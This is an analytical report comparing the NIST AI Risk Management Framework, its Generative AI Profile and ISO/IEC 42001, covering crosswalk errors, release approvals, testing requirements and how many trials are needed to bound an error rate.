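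However, the company may never hear about the change. NIST points out that developers often don't know how customers may use a system, and that customers may not recognise that their use carries different risks. The framework treats trustworthy AI as a shared responsibility of developers and deployers, but it can't force either to inform the other.

### What makes the framework voluntary

The framework is voluntary, and an organisation can apply all the subcategories or only some of them. The US Congress directed NIST to produce it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Once an organisation has a governance structure, it can carry out the functions in any order, though NIST expects most users to start with Map. A developer may still have outside reasons to use the framework, for example if a customer contract requires it or a state law rewards its use.

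The framework contains something close to a stop rule. If an AI system presents unacceptable risks, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. NIST's examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk. The rule is only a recommendation, and in less extreme cases the developer's own risk tolerance determines what counts as unacceptable. It is unclear whether ten dangerous summaries a month would count as severe harm that is already happening.

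NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may not be readily applicable where people can't yet specify a risk tolerance. It also acknowledges that using the framework won't by itself give an organisation the accountability, culture or incentives that effective risk management needs. Those depend on commitment from senior managers, who often also want the product released.

### The Playbook

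The Playbook is an online companion that suggests actions for achieving each of the 72 outcomes, with references and related guidance. NIST bases this material on best practices and research. The entries also include questions that an organisation can answer in its records. NIST doesn't expect organisations to follow every suggestion or to work through them in order, and lets them adapt the suggestions into their own internal guidance.

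Under Manage, for example, NIST suggests that organisations give the most oversight to the AI systems for which they tolerate the least risk, review those tolerances regularly, and document how they set them. The summary company would therefore record how it chose its tolerance of one error in 1,000. A reviewer could then see whether the figure came from doctors or from the sales department, but not whether it was right.

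Under the Govern function, NIST suggests that developers track the laws that apply to their industry and to the setting where people use the system, and train staff on them. Developers of medical software probably need this more than most, since health regulators may already have set requirements that limit how much risk a developer can choose to accept.

### Profiles

A profile adapts the framework to a particular situation. NIST describes several kinds but prescribes no template:

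- A use-case profile applies the functions to one setting, such as hiring or fair housing.
- A current profile describes how an organisation or sector manages AI risk today, and a target profile describes what it wants to achieve. The differences between the two show what work remains.
- A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many industries share, such as large language models or buying AI from suppliers.

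The summary company's current profile might record that its engineers test their own work, while its target profile might specify that outside doctors test it. The company would then need a plan and a budget for hiring the doctors. A target profile could also include release criteria, but only if the company chose to write them.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), is a companion to the main framework. It covers systems that produce text, images, sound or video, and applies across sectors. NIST published it in July 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, followed by about 35 pages of suggested actions under the four functions.

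Some of the risks are faults in a system's behaviour, such as harmful bias and what NIST calls confabulation, in which a system confidently presents false content. Others arise when people misuse a system, for example to plan a chemical attack, break into computers or make abusive images. The list also covers leaks of personal data, violent or hateful content, false information at scale, copyright infringement, environmental damage, excessive reliance on AI systems, and supplier components that nobody has checked properly.

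NIST and its public working group concentrated on four topics: testing before deployment, governance, incident disclosure and content provenance (where content comes from). The suggested actions mainly address these four. The risk descriptions also contain several warnings relevant to anyone planning a test.

The first concerns confabulation. A language model predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, and NIST describes false output as a natural result of that design. A developer therefore has little reason to assume that its tool's error rate is zero, and needs a test large enough to estimate it. NIST counts output that departs from the material a user supplied as confabulation, which includes the summary company's false allergy statements. A false answer can also come with invented citations or plausible reasoning, so testers have to check the summary against the record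 rather than rely on the tool's explanation of its conclusions.

NIST also warns that restrictions on a model's output can fail when a user words a request indirectly or in a new way. Passing a test of blunt requests for dangerous instructions is therefore weak evidence that the restrictions will hold. Average scores can also mislead, because models may perform worse in some languages and dialects, and a group for whom a system works badly can end up worse off than with no AI system at all. A hospital with many patients who don't speak English would want separate results for their records.

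Finally, people may defer too much to an automated system, especially as it becomes more reliable. The doctors who checked summaries in the company's test knew they were looking for errors. Doctors in a busy clinic may not look for them, so a realistic test would cover the doctor and the tool together. If it showed that doctors miss most errors, the company would have to rethink the oversight it planned under Map.

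The profile is out of date in one respect. NIST considered only risks for which evidence existed at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. It reported, for instance, that language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. That finding was about the models of the time, so a developer releasing a far more capable model in late 2026 can't use it as evidence about that model. NIST recommended continuing to assess this risk and said it might add risks in later editions.

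### From version 1.0 to the draft of version 2.0

When NIST published version 1.0 of the framework, it planned a formal review no later than 2028. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) notes in an introduction added later.

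Carrying out this instruction would have little direct effect on testing. None of the 72 subcategories mentions misinformation or climate change, although Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and managing models, could be read broadly as a reference to climate change. The wording on diversity, in the Govern 3 category and Map 1.2, is mostly about who takes part in the work. Removing it could change who reviews a system before release, and perhaps which problems they notice. The Generative AI Profile discusses misinformation at more length.

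On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The planned profile will point infrastructure operators to specific risk management practices to consider when they use AI. It would add to the framework without changing its core.

The draft of version 2.0 followed on 9 December, under the SI name. The graphic accompanying NIST's announcement shows the same four functions, but the version number suggests a substantial change, because NIST changes the first digit only for a major revision. The subcategories under each function could also differ, so a developer that cites Manage 1.1 in its release procedure will have to check the reference against the new text.

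NIST will update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework, so for now the suggested actions still follow version 1.0.

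## How do the lifecycle controls of the two frameworks correspond?

Suppose the insurer with the claims assistant already works to ISO/IEC 42001, and a customer asks whether it also follows the NIST framework. To reuse its existing records, the insurer needs to know which NIST outcomes they support. The quickest way to find out seems to be a crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one document with those of another. A crosswalk on NIST's website matches each of the NIST framework's 72 subcategories with at least one item in ISO/IEC 42001. Many of these matches make sense, but those for realistic testing and for the decision to release are among the weakest.

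### What the crosswalk contains

Microsoft provided the crosswalk, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page, which lists comparisons submitted by users of the framework. NIST staff check that each submission reflects the NIST framework accurately, but the page includes no such requirement for the other document. A listing doesn't imply that either document covers everything in the other.

The crosswalk uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, but its item numbers still match those in the published standard. It gives only the number and title of each ISO item, so readers need a copy of the standard to see what the matched items say. NIST has released a draft of version 2.0 of its framework, and if that version changes the subcategories, the NIST half of the table will also be out of date.

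The crosswalk lists about 280 matches between the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. About 80 are to clauses 4 to 10, which contain the requirements, and the other 200 are to the guidance in Annex B. For 34 of the 72 NIST subcategories, the only matches are to Annex B. A developer could justifiably exclude the Annex A controls with the same numbers, conform to ISO/IEC 42001 and have no evidence of those NIST outcomes, even though the crosswalk lists matches for them.

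*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a NIST guide written for cybersecurity and privacy, defines a crosswalk as a mapping that indicates that two items are related but not how. One of the more informative methods in the guide records whether two items are equal, one is a subset or superset of the other, they partly overlap, or they have no relationship. Whoever makes the comparison also states whether it concerns the items' wording, their meaning or the results of carrying them out. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 includes neither the type of relationship nor the basis for comparison. The results matter most to a developer collecting release evidence, because if one item about "monitoring" produces a plan and another produces an error rate, evidence for one is of little use for the other.

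Grading the matches between two frameworks can considerably change how closely they seem to correspond. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 — SP 800-53 Coverage* compares the ISO standard with NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, rather than with the AI RMF. It estimates how well the catalogue addresses each of 37 ISO items. The average is 53%, and no item reaches the 85% that would count as full coverage.

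### The matches by life-cycle stage

The crosswalk follows the order of NIST's four functions. The table below rearranges some of its matches by life-cycle stage, and the last column compares a developer's tasks under each framework.

| Stage | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and requirements | Clause 6.1.1, risk criteria | Map 1.5, risk tolerances | Close. The developer sets its own limit under both. |
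| Purpose and requirements | B.6.2.2, requirements and specification | Map 1.6, system requirements | Close. Map 1.6 also asks designers to consider the system's social setting. |
| Data | B.7.2 to B.7.6, data for AI systems | Map 2.3, scientific integrity and test design | Partial. The ISO items are about data for building the system, while Map 2.3 is mostly about planning tests. |
| Design | B.6.2.3, documentation of design and development | Map 2.1, tasks and methods | Partial. The ISO guidance covers more, including architecture and security threats. |
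| Testing | B.6.2.4, verification and validation | Measure 2.5, valid and reliable system | Partial. Both call for testing, but Measure 2.5 also calls for a successful result. |
| Deployment | B.6.2.5, deployment | Measure 2.5, and Measure 2.9, explained and validated model | Weak. The NIST outcomes are about understanding the system rather than putting it into use. |
| Deployment | B.6.1.3, development process; B.6.2.4, verification and validation; B.9.2 to B.9.4, responsible and intended use | Manage 1.1, whether to proceed | Partial. The ISO items mostly prepare for the decision. |
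| Operation | B.6.2.6, operation and monitoring; B.6.2.8, event logs | Measure 2.4, monitoring in production | Close. Both ask the developer to watch the system in use. |
| Retirement | B.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Govern 1.7, decommissioning | Weak. Retirement isn't part of the minimum in the ISO guidance. |

Risk limits are one of the closest matches in the crosswalk. If the insurer has written down that no more than 0.1% of coverage answers may wrongly deny cover, it can use that limit under both documents. The two items aren't quite equal, because Map 1.5 calls for documented tolerances while clause 6.1.1 doesn't expressly require written criteria. Both documents leave the insurer to decide how strict the limit should be, so the match doesn't show that the limit is strict enough.

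Independent review is harder to match. Under Measure 1.3, people who weren't front-line developers of a system help to assess it regularly. The crosswalk's matches for this measure include clause 9.2.2, on the internal audit programme. Both involve a person with some distance from the work, but that person examines different things in each. The insurer's internal auditor could establish that claims handlers tested the assistant, recorded the results and reported them to the right manager without reading any of the assistant's answers. That would be useful audit evidence, but Measure 1.3 also calls for someone to assess the assistant itself.

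Manage 2.1 calls for a developer to take into account the resources it needs to manage AI risks, along with viable alternatives that don't use AI. The crosswalk matches this outcome to clause 7.1, "Resources", and B.4.2, "Resource documentation", apparently only because they share the word "resource". Neither title is about alternatives. The nearest advice in Annex B is to check how well the existing non-AI process performs. That advice is in the guidance on operation and monitoring, which the crosswalk doesn't list for Manage 2.1.

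### Testing the crosswalk at the point of release

The NIST outcome Manage 1.1 is to determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. The crosswalk lists five ISO items for it, with verification and validation printed twice. The others cover the development process and the system's responsible and intended use. The list omits B.6.2.5, the guidance on the control under which developers ensure that a system meets the relevant requirements before deployment.

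Scarfone and colleagues' term "precedes" would describe some of these matches better. One item precedes another if a developer must complete it first. The insurer has to test version 3.2 of its assistant before it can sensibly decide whether to release it, so testing precedes the decision but doesn't replace it. Of the five items, only the development process comes close to an approval, because its guidance mentions release criteria and sign-offs. An employee who worked through the crosswalk could assemble test results, a statement of intended use and a written development process, and still have no record that anybody decided to release version 3.2.

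The matches for Measure 2.3 could lead to a worse mistake. Under this outcome, a developer measures how its system performs in conditions similar to those in which people will use it. The crosswalk matches it to data quality (B.7.4) and to operation and monitoring (B.6.2.6), but not to verification and validation. The company with the hospital summary tool found its handwriting problem through a test of this kind. If it had relied on monitoring instead, hospitals would already have been using the faulty summaries by the time it found the problem.

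Security has a similar gap. Measure 2.7, under which a developer evaluates security and resilience, has seven matches, including roles and responsibilities, design documentation and the impact assessment process, but none to verification and validation. The insurer could collect documents for all seven without anyone having tried to break into the assistant.

A match also can't mean equivalence. B.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, is matched to 15 subcategories. These include retiring a system and testing it in realistic conditions, which are different activities, so the control can't be equivalent to both.

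A missing match doesn't prove a gap in ISO/IEC 42001 either. The standard has controls for testing and deployment, but the crosswalk doesn't link them to some of the NIST outcomes they belong with. An insurer that used the crosswalk as a checklist could therefore assume a NIST outcome is covered when it isn't, or overlook a record it already has.

Some rows contain plain slips:

- Govern 5.2 appears twice, with different matches each time.
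- Map 1.4 has a match to "B.2.2 Customers", but B.2.2 is about the AI policy and the item on customers is B.10.4.
- Govern 3.2 has a match to "B.3.2 Management review inputs". B.3.2 is about AI roles, and the title belongs to clause 9.3.2.
- Map 1.5 has the right clause number, 6.1.1, with the title "Objective" instead of "General".

A reader can resolve most of these errors by checking the standard, but anyone who copies the table into compliance software will copy the errors too.

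### Attempts to combine the frameworks

Two papers from 2026 try to improve on simple crosswalks by adding a third document, the AI Act, the European Union's binding law on AI. In *UGAF-ITS*, Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) do this for transport systems that divide work among vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud services. They split the three documents into 154 obligations, of which 55 come from ISO/IEC 42001, 62 from the NIST framework and 37 from the AI Act. They label each obligation by topic, type and the evidence it requires, then classify the obligations as fully aligned, partially overlapping or specific to one document.

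Butt and colleagues merge the 154 obligations into 12 controls. Where obligations conflict, the merged control sensibly follows the strictest one that a developer can implement and keeps a link to the weaker ones. Their documentation control merges 18 obligations and exposes a difference that a plain crosswalk would hide. The AI Act lists what the documents must contain, while neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework specifies this in detail. A developer whose documents satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework could still fall well short of the AI Act's requirements.

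Butt and colleagues' software checks that each obligation links to at least one control, and all 154 do. The crosswalk on NIST's website would pass the same test, since every subcategory in it has a match. People still have to judge whether the links are right, and Butt and colleagues have not yet tested whether different people would label the same obligations the same way.

The second paper, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, August 2026), argues that tables of matching controls are incomplete and sometimes misleading. Dhiman, a technical program manager and the sole author, coded the principles, roles, risk concepts and evidence requirements in the official texts and related literature, and looked for common ground. The resulting taxonomy compares the three documents on five layers: their purpose, what they govern, how they conceive of risk, their controls and the evidence they produce.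 It also sorts their content into eight domains, such as data governance and human oversight. Dhiman illustrates the taxonomy with a credit-scoring system and a system that helps radiologists prioritise scans, but has not tested it in a real organisation.

Dhiman doesn't list individual controls that lack a counterpart. The paper instead identifies differences between the documents as wholes that no matching of controls can remove:

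- **Legal status.** The AI Act is binding and the other two documents are not. Of those two, only ISO/IEC 42001 can lead to a certificate, while a developer that follows the NIST framework attests to this itself.
- **What each document governs.** ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's management system, the NIST framework is about managing risk across a system's life cycle, and the AI Act regulates systems and the companies that supply or use them. One activity may therefore need both an organisation-wide control and a record for the particular system.
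- **The idea of risk.** Under the AI Act, a system's risk class depends largely on whether its purpose is on a list. A developer following the NIST framework measures risk in context, and could find that a system in the high-risk class has little residual risk.

Dhiman recommends recording these risk verdicts separately, so that a favourable measurement can't override a legal classification unnoticed. Butt and colleagues' merged controls would be simpler to run, but separate verdicts seem safer where they concern different questions.

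The taxonomy is less reliable in its details. For human oversight, it refers to "Annex A oversight controls", which don't exist. The insurer had to add human review as a control of its own.

### What a developer would still have to add

An insurer that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 will already have many of the policies, roles and risk assessments that the NIST framework describes. Depending on the controls it chose, it might still have to add:

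- an inventory of its AI systems (Govern 1.6), which the crosswalk matches only to the controls on documenting the resources behind a system;
- a process for retiring systems safely (Govern 1.7);
- a list of the risks it cannot or will not measure (Measure 1.1);
- a way for customers to appeal against an outcome as well as report a problem (Measure 3.3);
- a comparison with viable non-AI alternatives (Manage 2.1);
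- a recorded determination on whether deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1).

The framework is voluntary, so the insurer could leave some of these out, but it should then tell the customer which ones. For approvals, the *ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF Crosswalk* (2025), a separate comparison by the US standards committee INCITS, cites a clause on the approval process in the draft ISO/IEC guidance on impact assessment.

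A developer moving from the NIST framework to ISO/IEC 42001 has more formal work to do. The company with the summary tool could achieve all 72 NIST outcomes without defining the scope of a management system, auditing that system or writing a statement of applicability. The crosswalk does not show the gap left by the missing statement because it matches whole clauses. It matches Clause 6.1.3, which requires the statement, to five NIST subcategories on assessing and responding to risk, none of which requires such a document.

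The crosswalk also starts from the NIST side, so it omits any ISO item without a NIST match. All 38 controls appear, at least through their guidance, but clause 8.1, which obliges a developer to implement the controls it has chosen, is missing. So are clause 4.2, on what interested parties require, and clause 6.3, on planned changes to the management system. The company would have to read the standard to find these clauses, and it couldn't choose among them as it can among NIST's subcategories.

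Test results are probably the easiest evidence to reuse. In Dhiman's radiology example, one set of evidence from clinical validation, robustness tests and security work serves all three documents. The summary company could likewise use its doctors' comparison of 3,000 summaries for both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, as long as the record identifies the version they tested.

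## What evidence must exist before a release is approved?

Before the insurer releases version 3.2 of its claims assistant, ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to have risk criteria, a risk assessment, an impact assessment and a manager's acceptance of the risks that remain. If the insurer has also selected the controls on testing and deployment, it needs documented tests, a deployment plan, and requirements that the assistant meets before it goes live. The NIST framework describes similar records, plus a decision on whether to proceed. Both documents are fairly clear about which records should exist, but they leave most of the contents to the insurer, including how many tests it runs and how many errors it tolerates.

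### Testing and deployment in ISO/IEC 42001

Control A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation. In the full text, published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, the developer "shall define and document verification and validation measures" and "specify criteria for their use". These criteria are about using the tests, so the control doesn't expressly require a pass mark, and it doesn't expressly require anyone to run the tests either. That duty comes less directly from Annex B, which recommends evaluating the system against the developer's documented criteria, and clause 8.1, which requires enough records to give confidence that processes ran as planned. If the insurer's plan includes a test on 2,000 past claims, the insurer needs evidence that it ran that test, but if the plan includes only a short trial by five employees, evidence of the trial is enough.

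Control A.6.2.5 is stricter because it requires a result. The developer must document a deployment plan and "ensure that appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". Suppose the insurer has selected this control and written a requirement that the assistant wrongly deny cover in no more than 0.1% of answers. If the insurer releases a version that does so in 0.3%, an auditor can report a clear nonconformity. However, the control doesn't specify which requirements are "appropriate".

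According to the guidance in Annex B, the developer "should" have release criteria, which are requirements to meet before release and deployment. These "can" include passing tests, performance targets, user testing, and approvals and sign-offs. Since all four are optional, a developer whose only criterion is a manager's signature hasn't departed from the guidance. The deployment plan should also account for differences between the environment where engineers built the system and the one where it will run, and consider whether parts of the system go live separately, as when the insurer replaces the model but keeps the surrounding software.

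A failed test doesn't necessarily stop a release. When a system can't meet its criteria, Annex B recommends that the developer "reconsider or manage the deficiencies" of the intended use and the performance requirements, and consider how to address the effects on people. The developer can therefore choose to lower the requirements. It can also document in advance which factors, such as poor image resolution, would justify missing a performance target, and how it will handle the resulting poor performance.

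If the insurer measures an error rate of 0.3% and then raises its limit from 0.1% to 0.4%, the assistant meets the criterion. The change may still be recorded, because clause 7.5.3 requires control of changes to documents where applicable. A reviewer who compared the two versions of the criterion and their dates would see that the insurer raised the limit after measuring the error rate.

### Who accepts the remaining risk, and when?

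A developer can exclude controls A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.5 if it justifies the exclusion in its statement of applicability, but it must always meet clause 6.1.3, which requires it to "obtain approval from the designated management" for its risk treatment plan and for accepting the residual risks. This is the only approval of risk that ISO/IEC 42001 requires of every conforming developer.

The clause doesn't specify how senior the manager must be or what the manager must have read. The insurer could designate the head of the claims division, whose budget benefits from an early launch. The clause also doesn't expressly require a signature. But the developer has to keep documented information about its risk treatment process, and would struggle to prove an unrecorded approval to an auditor.

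The approval also applies to the plan rather than to a release. The insurer's manager might have accepted 24 wrong denials a month in a plan approved a year before version 3.2. If the employees who check the answers miss more errors than planned, nobody has accepted the higher number of wrong denials that results. Clause 8.3 requires an ineffective treatment to go through the process in clause 6.1.3 again, which includes management approval. But customers may have been using the assistant for months by the time the insurer has measured how many errors the employees miss.

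Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed or occur". Clause 8.4 requires it to repeat its impact assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed to occur". A first launch is presumably a significant change, but a developer has to infer this because neither clause mentions release.

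The small difference in wording matters when a supplier replaces the underlying model without warning. The insurer did not propose this change, so it triggers a new risk assessment but, on a literal reading, not a new impact assessment. The words "or occur" also allow the insurer to assess the risks of an update after it has gone live, which is too late to inform the decision to release it.

### The five NIST outcomes

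The NIST outcomes are not binding, but several describe the state of the evidence at release more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Their wording comes from version 1.0 because NIST is still collecting comments on its draft of version 2.0.

Map 1.5, on documenting risk tolerances, supplies the limit. Measure 2.5 calls for a developer to show that the system "to be deployed" is valid and reliable, and to document how far its results may not hold outside the conditions in which it was developed. It doesn't define what counts as showing validity and reliability. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a compilation by a US privacy organisation, lists actions that NIST suggests, including defining the conditions in which the system can operate, writing down the assumptions behind each measurement, and testing in situations that differ from the intended one. For example, the company with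 the hospital summary tool might test it on records from a hospital with a different computer system.

Measure 2.6 is the closest thing to a pass-or-fail rule in either document. Under it, the developer regularly evaluates the system for safety risks and shows that it is safe, that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely. The summary tool fails safely if it rejects a record with handwriting instead of guessing. NIST also says the safety metrics should reflect reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and how quickly people respond to failures. ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable list in its requirements.

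Under Manage 1.1, someone determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. It doesn't specify who decides and, unlike Map 1.5 and Manage 1.4, it doesn't mention a record. According to the NIST framework's main text, a decision to deploy should rest on an assessment of trustworthiness in context, so good test scores from another setting would not be enough.

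Manage 1.4 calls for documentation of residual risks "to both downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". This could mean that the developer documents the risks for these groups to read, or that it documents the risks they face. On the second reading, the summary company would document risks to the hospitals that buy the tool and the doctors who use it, but not to the patients, who could be harmed most. It would still consider patients under other outcomes, such as Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and magnitude of impacts. NIST defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, but does not explain how to add a privacy risk to a medical one.

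The table separates the existence of each record from its contents. The two ISO controls apply only if the developer has selected them.

| Text | What should exist | What it should contain | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 | Documented verification and validation measures | Criteria for using them | The tests, and which results count as a pass |
| A.6.2.5 | A deployment plan, and requirements that the system meets before deployment | Nothing specific | Which requirements are appropriate |
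| 6.1.3 | Management's approval of the treatment plan and residual risks | Nothing specific | Who approves, when and on what evidence |
| 8.2 | Results of every risk assessment | Levels of risk, compared with the risk criteria | The interval, and which changes are significant |
| 8.3 | Results of every risk treatment | Nothing specific, but the developer must verify that the plan is effective | How to verify this |
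| 8.4 | Results of every impact assessment | Consequences of deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse | The interval, and which changes are significant |
| Map 1.5 | Documented risk tolerances | Nothing specific | How much risk to tolerate |
| Measure 2.5 | A demonstration that the system is valid and reliable | Limits on how far the results apply | What counts as a demonstration |
| Measure 2.6 | Regular safety evaluations and a demonstration of safety | Residual risk within tolerance, safe failure, certain kinds of metrics | The tolerance, the tests and the exact metrics |
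| Manage 1.1 | A determination | Whether the system achieves its purpose, and whether to proceed | Who decides, and on what evidence |
| Manage 1.4 | A record of residual risks | All unmitigated risks to acquirers and end users | How to describe and combine them |

### Threshold, test method and number of trials

Neither document sets an acceptable failure rate, but Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends considering acceptable values for each metric in light of experts' recommendations and what interested parties expect "relative to existing non-AI practices". Sector rules may supply a figure. According to the University of Edinburgh slides, standards become more prescriptive as their domain becomes more specialised.

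*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues for a formal permission to operate high-risk systems. It claims that an organisation can comply fully with the NIST framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid, because the framework specifies no thresholds or decision rules. The paper is right about thresholds but slightly overstates the lack of decision rules, since Measure 2.6 requires that residual risk not exceed the tolerance. How strict that rule is depends on the tolerance the developer chose.

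Neither document requires a developer to set its limit before it sees the test results. In its review of governance for AI agents, *Beyond Task Success* (2026) notes that they also don't specify where in a system to apply a limit. If the insurer's assistant settles small claims by itself, the insurer could check an approval threshold once before launch or have the software check it before each payment, and the two designs would offer quite different protection.

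*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its field and the range of things it can do. On this principle, the insurer would set stricter criteria for an assistant that pays claims than for one that only answers questions. ISO/IEC 42001 loosely supports this principle, since Annex B mentions that some intended uses can require lower error rates.

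Both documents give some guidance on how to test but prescribe no particular test. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends assessment methods that reflect real use "as closely as possible", and notes that some assessments may need deliberately faulty data. NIST's Measure 2.3 also calls for realistic conditions. Separate documents give more detail. For example, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* gives an overview of testing AI systems, and NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* proposes a way to derive tests from objectives. A developer can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without using either of these.

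The number of trials comes up only indirectly. Annex B's advice on operation and monitoring recommends that a developer's criteria, metrics and target values "inform the amount of data" in an assessment. This is statistically sound, because testing for a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes far more cases than testing for one in ten, but Annex B gives no minimum or formula. NIST's Measure 2.1 calls for documentation of test sets, metrics and tools, so a reader could probably find out how many trials a developer ran, but the framework gives no number to compare it with.

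### Who tests, and which version?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires impartial auditors for the management system but doesn't require independent testers for the AI system. The guidance just quoted covers the testers' roles and expertise but not their independence. NIST's Measure 1.3 addresses independence, but using a colleague from another team is enough to meet it.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) takes a stricter position on software written by AI coding agents. It recommends treating the builder's own tests as development material, not as release evidence. A builder that has misunderstood a requirement is likely to repeat the mistake in its tests, which the program will then pass. Independent tests can also be wrong. In one of the paper's experiments, their raw results blocked correct programs, almost always because the tests were invalid. Someone therefore has to examine the evidence behind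 a failed test before acting on it. The insurer would need the same caution if an outside tester used an old policy wording and marked correct answers as wrong.

NIST's wording is somewhat better at identifying the exact version to be tested. Measures 2.5 and 2.6 both refer to the AI system "to be deployed", which most naturally means the one about to go live, but neither calls for a version number in the test record.

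ISO/IEC 42001 does not expressly require a developer to tie each test result to one version of a system, though several of its provisions come close. Clause 7.5.2 requires suitable identification for documents, Annex B lists change control among the matters to consider in development, and its advice on technical documentation mentions test records and updates. A careful developer could combine these into a record that links results to versions. Mavračić (2025) makes a related criticism in *Policy Cards*, arguing that ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework define what information must exist but not a verifiable, machine-readable form for it. Mavračić proposes a versioned file of rules that accompanies an AI agent. The software that checks the file requires at least one performance limit whose breach means automatic failure, but even this much stricter format lets the developer choose the limit's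 value.

### Who can block a release, and what happens to dissent?

Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the developer to decide who may block a release. Annex B's examples of areas that can need defined responsibilities include safety, security, human oversight and performance, but not authority over releases. The guidance on development mentions necessary approvals and sign-offs. If the developer's procedure makes a release wait for an approval, the person responsible for that approval can presumably block the release by withholding approval.

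Management's acceptance of residual risk works less well as a veto. If the designated manager refuses, the developer lacks the approval it needs, but clause 6.1.3 doesn't prevent it from designating someone else. NIST's Govern 2.3 assigns executives responsibility for decisions about deployment risks but doesn't establish whether a safety engineer can stop a release.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers dissent more fully. Under control A.3.3, the developer sets up a process for reporting concerns about its role with respect to an AI system. The guidance recommends options for confidentiality or anonymity, qualified staff with the power to investigate and resolve reports, timely escalation to management, and a response within an appropriate time. An engineer at the insurer who thinks version 3.2 is unsafe could report that concern through this process.

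The control isn't linked to the release decision. A developer could implement it fully and still approve the release while a report is under investigation. The developer wouldn't have to record in the approval that anyone disagreed, or explain why the manager went ahead. None of the five NIST outcomes above requires a record of disagreement. Reviewers who later ask what the manager knew at the time of approval would have to search a separate, possibly anonymous, set of files.

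### Which changes call for a new test?

Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 specify new assessments, but not new tests, after "significant" changes, and they don't define "significant". For impact assessments, Annex B's examples are significant changes to the purpose or context of use, the complexity of the technology or its level of automation, and the sensitivity of the data. The insurer's plan to let its assistant settle claims would clearly qualify, but retraining the assistant on newer claims might not. NIST's Measure 2.6 calls for regular safety evaluations, but a developer could run these once a year, regardless of what it had changed since the last one.

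*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) addresses the same problem at the level of software by examining when an existing evidence record may count for a new candidate version. The answer depends on inputs that the developer has to declare, such as the data and code behind a result. The study replayed 714 public pipelines to examine how often these declarations are incomplete. If the insurer doesn't record that its test relied on a certain file of policy wordings, nobody will know that a new file makes the old result doubtful. The paper proposes a release gate that "fails closed", meaning that missing or invalid evidence blocks the release. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework specifies this default.

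### Does internal use count as deployment?

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to AI that an organisation uses itself, and the impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 covers consequences from the "development, provision or use" of a system. If the insurer's claims staff start using the assistant before customers do, the insurer has to consider the risks of that use.

It is less clear whether the insurer must also meet its release requirements first, because A.6.2.5 applies "prior to deployment" and Clause 3 doesn't define deployment. Clause 3 does adopt the terms in ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, so a developer should check there before assuming that it can choose its own definition. The guidance on A.6.2.5 refers to "release and deployment" without distinguishing between staff and customers. NIST's five outcomes don't make that distinction either, though employees who use a system are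 plainly end users.

On a cautious reading, deployment begins when staff rely on the system for real work. Otherwise, a developer could call that use an internal pilot and give the system access to customer files and email without first checking it against the release criteria.

### Two developers with clean test results

In a hypothetical example, two companies, Alder and Birch, have each built an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The harmful action they worry about is a payment to the wrong account. Alder runs its agent on 30 invoices and Birch runs its agent on 3,000, and neither company sees a wrong payment.

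Both can report that they observed no harmful action in testing, but the results support very different conclusions. If an agent makes a wrong payment with probability *p* on each invoice, and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a wrong payment is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

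*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For Alder's 30 trials the bound is about 9.5%, and for Birch's 3,000 it is about 0.1%. For a customer with 1,000 invoices a day, Alder's test result is consistent with up to 95 wrong payments a day, and Birch's with up to one. These are upper bounds rather than estimates, so Alder's agent may be the better of the two, but Alder hasn't shown that it is.

Yet both companies could document that they met their own criteria:

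| Record | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criterion or tolerance (6.1.1, Map 1.5) | Wrong payments must be "unlikely", meaning that none occurs in the release test. | No more than 0.1% of invoices may lead to a wrong payment. |
| Test plan (A.6.2.4) | Run the agent on 30 invoices. | Run the agent on 3,000 invoices. |
| Release requirement (A.6.2.5) | No wrong payment in the test | No wrong payment in the test |
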